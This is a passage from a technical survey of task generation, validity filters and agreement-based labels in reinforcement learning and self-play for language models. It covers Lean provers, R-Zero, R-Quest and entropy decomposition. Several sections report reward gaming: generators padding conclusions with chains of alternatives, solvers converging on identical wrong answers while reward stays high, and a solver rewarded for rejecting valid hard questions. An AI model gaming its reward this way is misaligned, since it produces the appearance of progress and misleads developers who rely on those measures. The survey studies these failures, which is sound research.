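Some valid-looking tasks also show no progress, even when the solver occasionally gets them right. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (ICML, 2026), Chen, He and Zhao studied mathematics problems that a solver initially got right less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the solver got it right at least once during training but its final pass rate over 32 attempts was still below 10%.

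They trained each solver three times and kept only problems that fell into the same group every time. This reduces errors near the threshold, where a problem whose pass rate had risen to 15% would look unlearnable in 27% of single runs but in all three runs only 2% of the time. The table gives each group's share of the hard problems.

| Solver | Learnable | Unlearnable | Changed groups between runs | No success in at least one run |
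|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 25.6% | 30.2% | 20.7% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 31.6% | 21.9% | 8.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 14.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% | 47.2% |

One possible explanation was that the solver saw too few successes. Chen and colleagues adjusted each group of eight attempts to contain exactly one success, reusing an earlier success when necessary. The solver then improved more slowly on the learnable problems and still did not improve on the unlearnable ones. Using groups of 64 attempts or training on a larger model's solutions did not help either.

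They also considered two standard safeguards in the training algorithm, one that limits the size of each update and one that penalises moving away from the starting model. These affected both kinds of problem about equally, and loosening them made no difference. The gradients from failed attempts did not cancel those from successful ones either. GPT-5 then wrote similar problems and easier subproblems for the solver to practise on. The solver learned many of these but hardly got better at the original problems. One original problem was to find the positive integer x with x(x+1)(x+2)(x+3) + 1 = 379², and some of the practice problems differed from it in little more than the number on the right.

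For 100 problems from each group, Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 attempts per problem and averaged the gradients of those marked right. The gradients of easy problems pointed in similar directions, but the gradient of an unlearnable problem had little in common with that of any other problem, including other unlearnable ones. The successful attempts at unlearnable problems also contained worse reasoning, according to GPT-5-mini. In one example about wages, the solver adds up the first eight hours incorrectly, invents some later payments, and multiplies 44 by 3 to get the right answer, 132. Chen and colleagues conclude that the solver represents these problems badly and that reinforcement learning cannot easily fix this.

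Wrong reference answers could produce much of the same evidence. If a reference answer is wrong, only mistaken attempts can be marked correct, so those attempts will contain bad reasoning and their gradients may look unusual. Repeating them would not teach a sound method, and practice on versions of the problem with correct answers would lead the solver away from the reference answer. Chen and colleagues had another model check the answers to the practice problems, but report no audit of the original reference answers.

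Wrong answers are unlikely to account for all the unlearnable problems. The final answer is correct in all four examples of poor reasoning that the paper prints, although four examples are too few to judge the whole set. Further pretraining on 20 billion tokens also made the gradients of difficult problems more alike, which suggests a weakness in the solver. An audit of the unlearnable problems would show how many have wrong answers.

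Whether a problem counts as "unlearnable" also depends on when training stops. In longer runs, the pass rate on some of these problems rose sharply while performance on the validation problems fell, which suggests that the solver was memorising answers. Chakma and colleagues found that performance on supposedly resistant prompts did improve, though slowly, which is another reason to treat the label as provisional.

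### Progress that has not started

Task F, which the solver learns only after a long plateau, leads to the opposite error. During the plateau, the solver fails all 16 attempts before a stretch of training and all 16 after it, so measured progress on the task is zero, the same as for inverting a hash. TRAJVAL therefore gives both tasks a score of zero and samples them at the same minimum rate. The coin flip gets more training than either because its success rate sometimes rises by chance.

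Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, point out that past progress can't be used to rank tasks on which no progress has yet occurred. They therefore have a language model read the task descriptions before training starts and judge which tasks would help with others, and which skills suggest that the agent is ready for a new task. For example, once an agent in the game Craftax can collect 32 pieces of wood, the method trains it more on collecting 64, even if it has never collected that many.

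The experiments covered four difficult target goals, with five runs for each. Training only on the target ended with a success rate of zero every time. The full method reached 44% on entering a dungeon, 17% on collecting 64 pieces of wood and 79% on placing a furnace. A method based on past progress alone reached 2%, 0% and 0% on the same goals. On the fourth goal, defeating a skeleton, the full method learned faster but ended at about the same level. Most of the benefit came from favouring tasks that would help with the target, and less from judging when the agent was ready. This approach could help with task F if the pool contains suitable easier tasks and the language model identifies them.

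### The cost of training in order to measure

The most direct way to measure a task's value is to train on it and see what improves. The SOAR method trains a copy of the solver on each group of generated problems and rewards the generator according to how much the copy improves on reference problems. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation of SOAR, each step of generator training needed 16 of these training runs. The 256 problems in a step shared only two to four different rewards, which gave the generator little information about which individual problems had helped. Twenty steps of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours, compared with 95 for 200 steps of CompassPlay.

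Testing can take more compute than training, even when a single training run serves every task. In the main mathematics experiment, TRAJVAL's copy trains on 512 tasks for 20 passes, with 16 attempts per task in each pass, or about 164,000 attempts in total. If both solvers attempt each of the 17,398 tasks in the full pool 16 times, testing adds about 557,000 attempts.

A developer could score newly generated tasks the same way, using the two stored solvers and no further training. But the scores would measure progress from the original solver, so they would become less accurate as the solver in training improved. To update them, the developer would have to train and test a new copy.

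## Filters that check whether a task is valid and gradable

Pass rates, regret and learning progress are calculated from the solver's attempts, so they provide little information about a task the solver has never passed. An admission filter examines the task itself before it enters the training pool. The filter may run the generator's code, require a solution known in advance, or search for a proof. Each check rules out certain faults, but a task can pass all of them and still be unlearnable for any solver.

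### Running the program twice

When the task is to predict a program's output, the filter can run the program twice, as Absolute Zero does, and reject it if either run crashes or takes too long, or if the outputs differ.

Two runs still let through half of the programs that print a fair coin flip. With k runs, such a program passes with probability

1 / 2^(k−1)

so ten runs would still admit about one such program in 500. The runs must also differ in whatever affects the output. Python, for example, can order the words in a set differently each time the interpreter starts, so two runs within one process may agree while a run the next day does not. A program that prints the date passes unless midnight falls between the runs.

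An output can also be the same on every run and still be misleading. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 prints as 0.30000000000000004, so a solver that answers 0.3 fails. Repeating the run would never catch this.

### Starting from a known solution

A generator can also work backwards from a solution. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) does this to write practice problems for a model that has to solve one difficult programming problem. The generator writes a Python program, then writes a problem statement and test inputs to fit it. Running the program on those inputs gives the expected outputs. A filter rejects programs that crash, time out or give the same output for every input, as well as sets of tests that only repeat one another.

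Building a task's tests from a program's output guarantees that at least one program passes them. But a language model writes the problem statement, which may not match the program. If the program rounds down and the statement only asks for a rounded number, a sensible solution can fail. The tests can also reject other correct answers, for instance when a problem asks for any shortest route and there are several. Yoshiyama and colleagues also warn that the generator may drift toward problems that earn it reward but don't help with the original problem.

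In software repair, the known solution is the original code. PROPEL relies on this to check planted bugs. If an edit makes a passing test fail, the tests can detect the bug, and restoring the original code would fix it.

Repeating the tests makes this check less vulnerable to unreliable tests. A test that fails at random in 20% of runs has a 16% chance of passing before a harmless edit and failing after it. In a project with ten such tests, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is more than 80%. Requiring each test to pass five times before the edit and fail five times after it cuts the chance for a single test to about one in 10,000. Repetition doesn't help when a test requires something the task description leaves out, and audits have found such tests in existing collections.

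### Proved, disproved or neither

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every proof, so nobody needs a reference answer to tell whether an attempt succeeded. A Lean statement compiles if its symbols have definitions and fit together properly. A statement that compiles makes a definite claim, but the claim can be false. For example, "x + 1 < x for every real number x" compiles.

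A filter can therefore search for a proof of the statement and for a proof of its negation. A proof of the statement shows that the task has a solution, while a proof of the negation shows that no attempt can succeed. If the filter finds neither, the statement may be true but hard to prove, false but hard to refute, or impossible to settle from Lean's axioms. A longer search can settle more statements, but a failed search doesn't show which case applies.

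*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained its theorem prover, AlphaProof, to both prove and disprove statements. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, with several translations of each problem. For each attempt, a scheduling program picked a statement and chose at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove it. The attempt ended in a proof, a disproof or a timeout.

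The scheduler never retried a statement after a disproof. After a failure, it gave the next attempt more computation, up to a limit. It lowered the priority of statements that stayed unsolved over a set number of attempts and of statements that AlphaProof proved every time. The prover learned from both proofs and disproofs, so even a bad translation could be useful practice. The share of undecided statements fell throughout training, but some remained at the end.

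AlphaProof's ability to disprove statements also helped at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so another model suggested hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones, which left more time for the rest.

*DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) had already used the same symmetry to save computation, by searching for a proof and a disproof of each statement at the same time. At least 20% of its machine-translated statements were incorrect even after a quality filter, and a prover that looked only for proofs would have used its full search budget on each of them without success.

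A short search for disproofs can miss many false statements. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) started from a large collection of machine-translated problems and removed any whose negation a prover could prove in eight attempts. They then asked GPT-5 mini to look for false statements in a sample of 5,000 of the remaining problems, and it labelled 1,677, about a third, as unsolvable. Some of those labels may be wrong. The researchers had also removed problems that provers solved easily, which would have raised the share of false statements among the rest.

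Lean cannot check whether a statement means the same as the problem it came from. Experts judged 60% of AlphaProof's translations of 50 Olympiad problems correct, but only a third of the translations of combinatorics problems. *Aristotle* (2025) describes another Lean prover, which uses a model to judge whether each formal version is faithful to the informal proof and discards those that are not. A mistranslated statement can still be a sound exercise, but it may not teach what the original problem would have.

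### Contradictions that look like hard tasks

The effect of a contradiction depends on where it occurs. If a Lean problem assumes that x is both greater than 2 and less than 1, a solver can prove whatever the problem asks by pointing out the conflict, because anything follows from contradictory assumptions. Bailey and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to count such problems as solvable, which is logically correct, though the solver learns little about the intended subject from them.

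A contradiction in the required output has the opposite effect. No program can return a number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3, so the solver fails every time, just as it would on a very hard task.

Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) had to deal with specifications of this kind in *Propose, Solve, Verify*. Their generator writes formal specifications for Rust programs. Each has preconditions, which describe the permitted inputs, and postconditions, which describe the required output. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the precondition is that the list is not empty, and the postconditions are that the output is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. The solver writes a program and the hints needed to prove it correct, and a tool called Verus tries to verify that the program meets the specification for every permitted input.

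Before the solver starts, a filter attaches each specification to a dummy program and tells Verus to accept the program without checking it. On average, 47.7% of the distinct specifications passed. Without this filter, the solver would have used 2.1 times as much computation on its attempts, with no benefit. If Verus doesn't check the dummy program, it will also accept postconditions that contradict each other, although Wilf and colleagues describe the filter as a test of logical consistency as well as syntax.

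The solver then makes ten attempts at each of these specifications. If all ten fail, the system labels the specification "impossible", whether it is contradictory or merely too hard. A contradictory specification does little harm beyond wasting ten attempts, because the solver trains only on programs that Verus has verified. The label also affects the generator's prompt, which includes three examples from each of four difficulty levels, including "impossible". The system requests that a quarter of the new specifications be at that level.

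Wilf and colleagues had another reason to ignore failures. Verus is sound, so any program it accepts meets the specification, but it sometimes rejects correct programs because it cannot complete the proof. An algorithm like GRPO would then push the solver away from correct programs. Filtering out the rejected programs still helped. The solver's single-attempt success rate on one benchmark was 65.6% with the full system, but only 31.8% when it trained on all its programs, verified or not.

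Contradictory preconditions could do more harm to this system than contradictory postconditions. No input can satisfy contradictory preconditions, so any program meets the specification and the task looks easy. The task's solutions pass formal verification and can enter the training data, even though they do nothing useful.

Contradictions are easier to catch in subjects where software can solve the task directly. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, train a model on planning problems, such as how much of each product a factory should make. The generator writes a description in words and the matching equations, and a conventional optimization program such as Gurobi solves the equations. The generator gets no reward if the constraints conflict, if the objective can improve without limit, or if the program doesn't find the best value.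 This check covers only the equations, but the model attempting the problem is given only the description. If the description omits a constraint, a correct answer to the problem as described can be marked wrong.

### Training with and without a filter

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a filter matters compared with the rewards. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs and predicted their output. In the filtered runs, a program entered the pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. In the unfiltered runs, every response the system could parse as a task entered the pool.

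They also varied the rewards. The solver received reward for matching either the interpreter's output or its own other attempts at the same task. The generator received 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the interpreter's output or the output the generator had given for the task.

They ran the same experiment in a small language made for the purpose, with 15 operators and two integer variables. Every valid program outputs a single integer, the interpreter is deterministic, and the model had never seen the language in pretraining. The table lists the accuracy for the seven combinations they tried.

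| Filter | Generator's reward uses | Solver earns reward for | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Interpreter's output | Matching the interpreter | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Interpreter's output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter's output | Matching the interpreter | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own claim | Matching the interpreter | 0.006 | 0.58 |
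| Off | Interpreter's output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

In Python, every filtered run ended up performing much better than the untrained model, and every unfiltered run much worse. The choice of reward made little difference.

In the unfiltered runs, a solver rewarded for agreement among its attempts learned to give the same answer in all 16, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 steps, its reward was close to the maximum and its accuracy close to zero. This happened sooner when the interpreter's output determined the generator's reward. Pu and colleagues think this generator wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the attempts to agree.

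Solvers rewarded for matching the interpreter failed because the pool filled with programs whose output was ambiguous. Some programs depended on the order of items in a set, which can change from run to run, and others depended on side effects or how Python displays decimals. In the small language, where such programs cannot exist, these solvers stayed near their starting accuracy. Solvers rewarded for agreement got worse even in the small language, so ambiguous output cannot be the only cause of their collapse.

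The results in the small language are less precise, since each score comes from 150 problems and has a standard error of about 0.04. The gains with a filter could be partly due to chance, but the falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large for chance to explain. The Python experiment does not isolate the effect of randomness, because turning the filter off admits programs that crash as well as programs whose output varies.

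Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the rejected tasks into the pool, using the generator's own claims and the agreement reward. With 5% admitted, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its accuracy on test programs fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with 20% admitted, but only 0.004 with 40%. Even with 40% admitted, a broader average that included other kinds of task stayed slightly above its starting level, so a developer who tracked only that average could have missed the collapse.

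In a second experiment, the filter was strict for the first 150 steps and then admitted 5% of the rejected tasks. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the filter stayed strict. Pu and colleagues do not explain why admitting the same 5% reduced accuracy more when it started later.

The share of bad tasks in the pool also depends on how many the generator writes. If a filter admits all good tasks and 5% of bad ones, bad tasks make up about 5% of the pool when half the generated tasks are bad, and nearly half of it when 95% are. Rewarding the generator more when the solver fails can push it to write more bad tasks.

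### Valid problems that teach nothing useful

A strict filter does not ensure that the tasks are worth solving. Bailey and colleagues studied this in Lean, starting a solver and a generator from the same 7-billion-parameter prover. They aimed to solve as many as possible of the 3,323 problems left after their checks. In each round, the solver attempted every problem eight times, and the generator wrote a related, simpler problem for each one still unsolved. The generator earned nothing for problems that the solver never solved or that were among the easiest 30% of the batch. For the others, its reward was 1 minus the solve rate.

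Over a long run, the generator learned to write needlessly complicated problems. Many had conclusions that were long chains of alternatives, such as "A or B or C or D". Proving any one alternative is enough, so much of the difficulty may have been in finding one that was true. Such conclusions appeared in fewer than 10% of the original problems but eventually in over 80% of the generated ones, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times its normal length. The solver had more solvable problems to train on than before, but this did not help it solve more of the original ones.

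To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues added a third model, the Guide, which scores each generated problem:

score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance to the unsolved problem ranges from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the problem contains assumptions that a proof does not need, and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is 0. The generator's reward is this score multiplied by the reward for difficulty, so a valid problem of the right difficulty gets no reward if its conclusion is a complicated set of unrelated alternatives.

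With the Guide, the conclusions stayed about as long as those of the original problems, and chains of alternatives stayed about as common. The solver also solved more of the original problems at every point in training than it did without the Guide. Extrapolating from fitted curves gives an eventual solve rate of 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. That difference is small, because the predictions vary by about 1.1 points depending on which data go into the fit.

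Another comparison gives stronger evidence that validity and difficulty are not enough. Given no unsolved problem and no Guide, the generator still produced many difficult but solvable problems, but training on them worked no better than training on the original problems alone. The full method solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that the best ordinary training run never solved.

Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's rules by watching a long trial run, noting faults in the generated problems and telling the Guide to penalize them. The rules therefore cover faults the researchers had already seen, and the Guide does not learn during training. The researchers expect harder problems to need a Guide that learns which exercises help.

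### The six tasks

The table shows the checks applied to the six example tasks. For tasks that don't involve running a program, the first check is to grade the same answer twice.

| Task | Two runs | Built from a known solution | Search for proof and disproof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: valid, 2% pass rate | Passes | Passes | Proved or undecided |
| B: wrong reference answer | Passes | Cannot occur if the statement matches the solution | Disproved, if the search is strong enough |
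| C: fresh coin flip | Passes half the time | Passes if one run supplies the answer | Has no fixed statement to prove |
| D: inverting SHA-256 | Passes | Passes | Proved, using the generator's input |
| E: missing number | Passes | Passes if the statement omits a number | Disproved, unless the translation adds the number |
| F: learnable after a plateau | Passes | Passes | Proved or undecided |

Task E, the pencil problem, shows how much can depend on the translation into Lean. A faithful translation would state that removing ten pencils from six boxes leaves 62, however many pencils each box holds. A prover can refute this by trying ten per box, which leaves 50. But if the translation includes the generator's assumption of twelve per box, the formal statement is true and passes.

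Task D passes all of these checks. SHA-256 always gives the same hash for the same input, so repeated runs agree. The generator can choose a random input, compute its hash and show the solver only the hash, which guarantees that a solution exists. In Lean, the task becomes the statement that some input has this hash, and the generator's input proves it. The task can also be a planted bug. Suppose a project stores a random key and a test compares the key's hash with a fixed value. Deleting the key makes the test fail and restoring it makes the test pass, but the solver has no practical way to recover the key.

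A rule like the one Jiang and colleagues use would reject D, because it requires a conventional program to find the solution from the problem alone, and no program could do that for D. If the program ran out of time on a valid problem, the rule would reject that problem too, even though a solver might learn to handle it.

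## Agreement and disagreement among solvers

Many questions have answers that no program can check. A developer can still compare solvers' answers, but these may vary either because one solver changes its answer between attempts or because several solvers each stick to a different answer. Good forecasters would all give even odds on a fair coin flip, and more training would not change that. If forecasters confidently contradict each other about a fixed fact, some of them are wrong and have something to learn.

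### Splitting the entropy in two

Suppose several solvers attempt the same question many times. Solver i's answers follow a distribution pᵢ, and pooling everyone's answers gives the average distribution p̄. The entropy of the pool then splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = average of H(pᵢ) + mutual information

The average of H(pᵢ) measures how much each solver's own attempts vary. The mutual information, which is the rest of the total entropy, measures how much the solvers differ from one another. The table shows this calculation, in bits, for five solvers and a yes/no question.

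| Each solver's chance of answering yes | Total entropy | Average within solvers | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for all five | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% for three, 0% for two | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 90% for four, 10% for one | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 100% for all five, but the answer is no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, 60% of the pooled answers are yes, so the total is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.97. The values in the last row would be the same if the correct answer were yes. *Position*, a 2026 ICML paper, argues more generally that most such measures capture how consistent a model's answers are, so they miss answers that are stable and wrong.

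Researchers usually treat the within-solver part as irreducible randomness and the mutual information as reducible uncertainty. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) spells out the reasoning. Fixing one hypothesis about the world removes any doubt about which hypothesis is right, so any spread left in its predictions must come from the world itself.

This reading fits language models poorly. A solver that makes mistakes in half its attempts at a long multiplication has high within-solver entropy, even though the product is fixed and training might remove the mistakes. The opposite error can occur on task C, the fresh coin flip. RLVR does not teach a solver to answer heads and tails with equal probability, because always answering heads passes as often as guessing. Random updates may push different solvers toward different fixed answers. If three of five solvers always answer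 heads and the other two always answer tails, the mutual information is 0.97 bits on a task with nothing to learn.

### Active learning and exploration

This decomposition has long been used in active learning, where a learner chooses which examples people should label. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) traces this use to work by Houlsby and colleagues in 2011. The learner keeps several candidate models and selects the example whose label should reveal the most about which model is right.

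In the second row of the table, five equally plausible candidates leave log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of uncertainty. A label of yes would leave three candidates and a label of no would leave two, so the average uncertainty afterwards is

0.6 × log₂ 3 + 0.4 × log₂ 2 = 1.35 bits

The label therefore provides 0.97 bits of information, equal to the mutual information. In the first row, either label would leave all five candidates as plausible as before, so it provides no information.

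In 2019 Deepak Pathak, Dhiraj Gandhi and Abhinav Gupta used disagreement to deal with the noisy television. Their agent trains several networks to predict what it will see next, and its reward is the variance of their predictions. Suppose a pixel on the television is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Networks that minimise squared error all end up predicting 0.5, so the variance falls to zero even though the average squared error stays at 0.25. In an unfamiliar room, five networks might predict 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a variance of 0.09, so the agent would get more reward from visiting the room than from watching the television.

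This works because the networks learn to predict the average outcome, so their predictions converge even when the outcome is random. Training on pass-or-fail marks doesn't push solvers to converge in this way.

### Objections to the decomposition

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) questions both measures and the idea that the two kinds of uncertainty sum to the total. According to *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024), one of its objections is that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. Five solvers that know nothing about a question might each choose uniformly at random among the possible answers, and the mutual information would then be zero.

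*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses variance instead of entropy, which avoids some of these problems. If p is a solver's chance of answering yes and p̄ is the average across solvers, then

p̄(1−p̄) = average of p(1−p) + variance of p across solvers

When yes is the correct answer, p is the pass rate and p(1−p) is the learnability score. So a filter that ranks tasks by learnability favours the part that this decomposition labels irreducible. Because neither formula distinguishes the coin flip from the long multiplication, the decomposition wrongly labels the multiplication irreducible and the filter wrongly favours the coin flip.

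Using only a few solvers also limits the values that mutual information can take. If five solvers never vary their answers to a yes/no question, their mutual information can only be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) analyse such gaps in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. They find that with N solvers, mutual information and average within-solver entropy constrain each other whenever that average is below 1/N bits. They prove the shape of the gaps' boundary for questions with two possible answers and conjecture it for questions with more.

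Suppose four solvers are certain the answer is "yes" and the fifth gives "no" a 5% chance. The average within-solver entropy is 0.057 bits and the mutual information is only 0.024 bits, although all the variation comes from one solver that differs from the rest. In Christensen and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, the share of uncertainty attributed to disagreement shrank as the networks grew, to about 20% for the largest, but adding networks raised that share. Low disagreement among a few large, confident solvers is therefore weak evidence that they have nothing left to learn.

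A small number of attempts creates the opposite bias. If five solvers each have a 50% chance of answering yes and make eight attempts each, chance differences between them produce an apparent mutual information of about 0.08 bits, when the true value is zero.

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tested whether mutual information was higher on questions where a language model's answers were further from the truth. They used three models from different developers, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. On trivia questions with one correct answer, mutual information scored 0.85 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing.

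They then used questions with several correct answers, such as naming one component of the fire triangle (heat, fuel or oxygen), and estimated how likely each answer should be from how often Wikipedia mentions it. On two such sets, the scores fell to about 0.50 and 0.59. The Wikipedia counts are only a rough standard, since nobody has shown that a well-trained model would match them, but a fall to chance level is hard to attribute to rough counts alone.

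Tomov and colleagues also explain why the measure works when each question has one correct answer. If a solver's most common answer appears 30% of the time, the correct answer can appear at most 30% of the time, so widely spread answers must mean frequent errors. When a question has several correct answers, equally varied answers could all be correct. A developer who uses disagreement to find learnable tasks therefore has to know beforehand that each task has only one correct answer.

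A developer can use disagreement to help check this by varying the question instead of the solver. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) has a model write several clarified versions of a question and compares the answers to them. For task E, the pencil problem with a missing number, the clarifications might specify ten, twelve or twenty pencils per box. The answers would be 50, 62 and 110, which would show that the original question was ambiguous. If the model's clarifications all specify twelve, however, the answers will agree and the method will miss the ambiguity.

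### R-Zero and its majority labels

R-Zero uses agreement both to reward its generator and to supply its reference answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, have the solver answer each new question ten times. The most common answer becomes the majority label, and s is the share of answers that match it. The generator's reward is

max(0, 1 − 2 × |s − 0.5| − repetition penalty)

The penalty is the share of the batch with similar wording. After a few updates, the generator writes 8,000 questions. The solver trains only on those where three to seven of its ten answers match the majority label, and it receives a reward of 1 for each new answer that matches the label, after which the cycle repeats.

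The formula resembles rewards based on pass rates, but s measures agreement, and no one has checked the label. Suppose that in task E, six attempts assume ten pencils per box and answer 50, while four assume twelve and answer 62. Before any penalty, the generator earns 0.8 for this question, close to the maximum. The question passes the filter, and the solver trains to answer 50. The generator earns 0.2 even for a question that draws ten different answers, but nothing for one that the solver always answers correctly.

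The method still raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to about 49 points over three rounds, before the average fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Huang and colleagues describe the filter as a form of quality control, because low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or its label is unreliable. Without the filter, the mathematics average was 47.4 instead of 49.1.

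The majority labels became less accurate from round to round. Taking GPT-4o's answers as correct, Huang and colleagues found that the labels were 79% accurate in the first round and 63% in the third. In a separate check with Gemini as the judge, third-round accuracy was 49%.

They doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse after a round in which 71% of the labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until 49% were correct. They suggest that a model that trains only on its own output may lose diversity or amplify its own biases. But a smaller model may tolerate fewer wrong labels. Counting wrong labels also hides the problem of invalid questions, which have no correct label.

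### What the agreement filter let through

Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol judge R-Zero's questions, and the share it rated valid fell from 76.5% to 39.5% by the fifth round. Their version of the agreement filter kept questions with agreement between 30% and 80%, and only 27.64% of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid. These figures imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass the filter as a valid one.

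A likely reason is that a competent solver's answers mostly agree on a valid question but split on an invalid one with two natural readings. As the solver improves, the filter rejects more of the valid questions as too easy. This is consistent with the finding that R-Zero did worse without the filter, because the filter also removes questions that are too easy or produce scattered answers, which may have outweighed the harm in the early rounds.

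To test whether invalid questions hurt the solver, Li and colleagues made two training sets of 1,273 questions each. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set, and in the other GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them while trying to keep the subject and difficulty the same. Solvers trained on the two sets did about equally well at first, but the final averages were 49.91 with the repaired questions and 46.54 with the invalid ones.

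The untrained model scored 46.17, so training on the original set had barely improved it by the end, even though 60% of the set's questions were valid. The repaired questions may also have been better in other ways, since a much stronger model had rewritten them. The experiment is still better evidence than the fall in validity alone, which happened alongside many other changes.

Repetition was one of those changes. In a sample of 200 filtered questions from the fifth round, three types of exercise made up 59.5%. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so it missed much of this. It split the most common type into 22 groups, each with only a small penalty.

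### R-Quest

Li and colleagues designed R-Quest to address both problems. The solver first learns to reject invalid questions, using 1,943 questions from R-Zero that GPT-5.6-Sol had sorted into valid and invalid. It earns 1 for a correct answer or a correct rejection, −0.5 for rejecting a valid question, and 0 for a wrong answer.

In the main loop, the solver examines each new question nine times. Let u be the share of attempts that reject it. If the question survives, the solver answers it ten more times, and s is again the share that match the most common answer. The generator earns

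½ − u, if more than half the attempts reject the question

novelty × min(s, 1 − s), otherwise

The reward is thus negative for a rejected question and at most 0.5 for an accepted one. Novelty is 0 if a frozen copy of the original model finds that any of eight other questions from the batch is the same type of exercise, and 1 otherwise. A question whose type makes up 10% of the batch gets a novelty of 1 about 43% of the time, and one whose type makes up 30% only 6% of the time. The solver then trains on the accepted questions with majority labels, as in R-Zero. A tenth of its training data still comes from the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol sorted.

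| After ten rounds | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Average on seven mathematics benchmarks (46.17 before training) | 34.60 | 51.92 |
| Majority label correct, valid questions only | 2% | 55% |

R-Zero peaked at 49.10 in the third round, and R-Quest scored above that in every round. From the fourth round on, at least 94.5% of R-Quest's new questions were valid. A version without the validity check collapsed in the later rounds, while one without the novelty check declined more mildly and stayed above the untrained model.

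R-Quest depends on a stronger model, but only at the start. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the questions used to teach the solver what "invalid" means, and it also judged the validity of the questions the system later produced. The high validity figures therefore partly measure how well the solver learned GPT-5.6-Sol's standards, though the benchmark scores do not have this problem. The developer of the strongest model would have no stronger model to provide the labels, and would need people or formal checks instead.

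The reward for rejection also makes it harder to tell invalid questions from hard ones. If the solver can't solve any of a group of questions that look alike to it, answering them earns nothing. Rejecting them all earns 1 for each invalid question and loses 0.5 for each valid one, for a net gain if fewer than two-thirds are valid. If the solver can solve the valid ones, rejecting the whole group earns more than answering only if fewer than 40% are valid. The instructions prohibit rejecting a question just because it is difficult, but the reward encourages it.

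The results on 297 held-out questions are consistent with this. After ten rounds, the solver rejected 86% of the invalid questions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on valid and invalid questions, was 73%, so it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. A majority vote over nine attempts may make fewer such mistakes. If the rejected valid questions are mostly hard, though, the check removes some of the tasks that a generator is supposed to find.

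### Errors that solvers share

If five solvers each got 20% of yes/no questions wrong and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only 0.03% of questions. If they always made the same errors, all five would be wrong on 20%. For solvers whose errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging N of them reduces error about as much as averaging this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

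With a correlation of 0.5, five solvers count as 1.7, and no number of solvers can count as more than 2.

Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers often build new ones from the same older models, so their errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. More accurate models also shared more errors. Wrong reference answers could explain part of this, because two models that both found the true answer would be marked as making the same mistake.

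Whether two models make the same error can also depend on chance in sampling, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times. For any two models, it compares all 25 pairs made of one attempt from each. It then divides the number of pairs with the same wrong answer by the number with at least one wrong answer. Suppose one model wrongly answers C three times, another does so twice, and their other answers are right. Six pairs share the wrong answer and 19 contain at least one wrong answer, so the result is 6/19, or 0.32. A developer could use this measure to choose solvers that fail in different ways.

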